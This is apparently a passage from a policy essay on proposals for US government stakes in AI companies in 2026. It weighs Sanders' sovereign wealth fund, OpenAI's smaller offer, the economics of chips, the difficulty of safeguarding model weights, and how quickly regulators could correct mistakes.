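American politicians spent the second half of 2026 discussing a less drastic step. Early in June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half of the leading AI companies. Within days President Trump confirmed that he was considering government stakes too. He told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*), and OpenAI had already suggested a public wealth fund that would pay households.

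Sanders wants a say in how AI companies are run as well as a share of their money. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Seven commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could resist decisions that threatened jobs. The fund could pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, which Sanders estimated would initially be about $1,000 a person.

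For roughly 340 million Americans, that comes to $340 billion a year, which implies a fund of $6.8 trillion and AI businesses worth twice as much. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when trading began. At that value, the public's half would be worth $1 trillion and would be expected to pay out $50 billion a year. Other shareholders would receive the same amount, so Anthropic would need to distribute $100 billion a year, more than twice its annual revenue at the 2026 rate.

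The bill would also make it harder to raise capital. When a company issued new shares, even to its own staff, it would have to give the government half of them, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Investors would pay for only the other half. The fund would also get board seats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports the research service's warning that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

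OpenAI's offer was much smaller. In July it had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, which *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) links to worries about conflicts of interest in regulation. A stake of that size would bring in little. If a company made $100 billion in taxable profit and paid the full federal rate of 21 per cent, the government would already receive $21 billion. A 5 per cent claim on the remaining $79 billion would add about $4 billion, the same as raising the tax rate by four percentage points. Dario Amodei suggested in June that taxes could pay for income support, which would avoid making the regulator a shareholder.

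Ethan Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may have a different motive, which is to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. The example of the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted reactors while it licensed them, suggests that such insurance could compromise safety. The American Action Forum, in *An End to AI Competition*, also expects perverse incentives from giving the government a role in the boardroom. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), however, argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes.

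Trump told Time magazine in late September that he would not nationalise the AI laboratories but "might" take shares in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a government stake in the company. By November the government had announced investments of more than $30 billion in other industries across nearly 50 deals, including a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel.

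Harder (2026) reports in *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook* that Democrats were divided over whether to continue the policy. Jennifer Granholm, a former energy secretary, was open to small holdings for national security reasons. Representative Sean Casten feared that no later president could sell the Intel stake without wrecking the share price. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks the deals, defends public money as patient capital for risky projects. He counts $28.5 billion of private investment alongside it, slightly less than one private dollar for each public dollar so far.

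### Is AI a natural monopoly?

State ownership and regulated monopoly both made most sense where one supplier could serve customers more cheaply than several could. Training a model is a large fixed cost, like laying electric cables under a town, so two companies that each pay it spend more in total than one company would to serve the same customers.

But a second AI model may be better than the first, whereas a second set of cables only delivers the same electricity. Customers can also switch models without new cables, and they don't need to use the same one as their friends, so Vail's argument for a single telephone network doesn't apply. Several companies were still paying to train their own models in 2026. The leading company could still gain a monopoly if it used its AI to improve its next model so quickly that no one else could catch up, but that monopoly would come from its lead rather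 than from the cost of duplication.

### What would be left after a crash?

British railway investors lost heavily in the 1840s, but trains still run on the track they funded. AI companies are also spending heavily, though so far much less relative to the economy. IANS cites a projection that AI investment in the United States will reach nearly $600 billion in 2026, or roughly 2 per cent of GDP, compared with 7.3 per cent for British railways in 1847.

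Much of the money spent on AI goes to chips. Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy scholar at Princeton, argued in *Lifespan of AI Chips* (2025) that they may be useful for only one to three years, although companies spread their cost over five or six. Chips bought for $60 billion cost $10 billion a year if they last six years and $20 billion a year if they last three. Buildings, power connections and published research would outlast a crash, but the chips, which are the most expensive part, would not.

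Short-lived equipment also changes the bargain between companies and the state. An option to buy after 21 years, like Gladstone's for railways, would be worthless for a data centre because the equipment would be scrap by then. A company that must replace its chips every few years is also less exposed to broken government promises than a railway was, because it can stop investing soon after one is broken.

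### Can anyone guard software like uranium?

Plans for an international owner of nuclear technology relied on uranium being scarce and its processing plants being hard to hide. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND compared AI with four earlier technologies in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) and found that controls on physical assets work differently from controls on non-physical ones such as encryption software. Nuclear-style rules suit AI only if dangerous systems need resources that are expensive and easy to monitor.

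Training the most advanced models requires chips that very few factories make and large data centres that use conspicuous amounts of power. An international owner could therefore watch for unauthorised training much as the Lilienthal board hoped to watch for enrichment plants. It would have far more trouble finding a stolen copy of a model. Under Forethought's draft treaty, each model would be encrypted and divided among the founders to prevent theft, if engineers can make that work.

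### Is there time to correct mistakes?

Earlier governments often chose badly and had years to correct their mistakes. Congress created a railway regulator in 1887 but did not let it set rates until 1906. Congress broke up the electricity holding companies three decades after the first ones appeared, and took nearly 20 years to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation.

Bostrom expects AGI to move too fast for this. He thinks much would depend on the judgement of a few people, and suggests placing officials inside the companies or having the companies meet regularly with a government task force. That might be quick enough, but officials who work closely with companies can easily come to defer to them, as Japan's nuclear regulator did. Thierer trusts trial and error more, and would rather apply existing laws and fix problems as they appear. His approach works if early failures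 are small enough to learn from, but people who fear losing control of AGI doubt they will be.

Intelsat's members dealt with uncertainty by agreeing to renegotiate later. The AGI treaty would do the same, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first. But America's partners accepted a weak position in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the American lead in AGI might grow instead. The United States would then have little reason to give up votes at the renegotiation.
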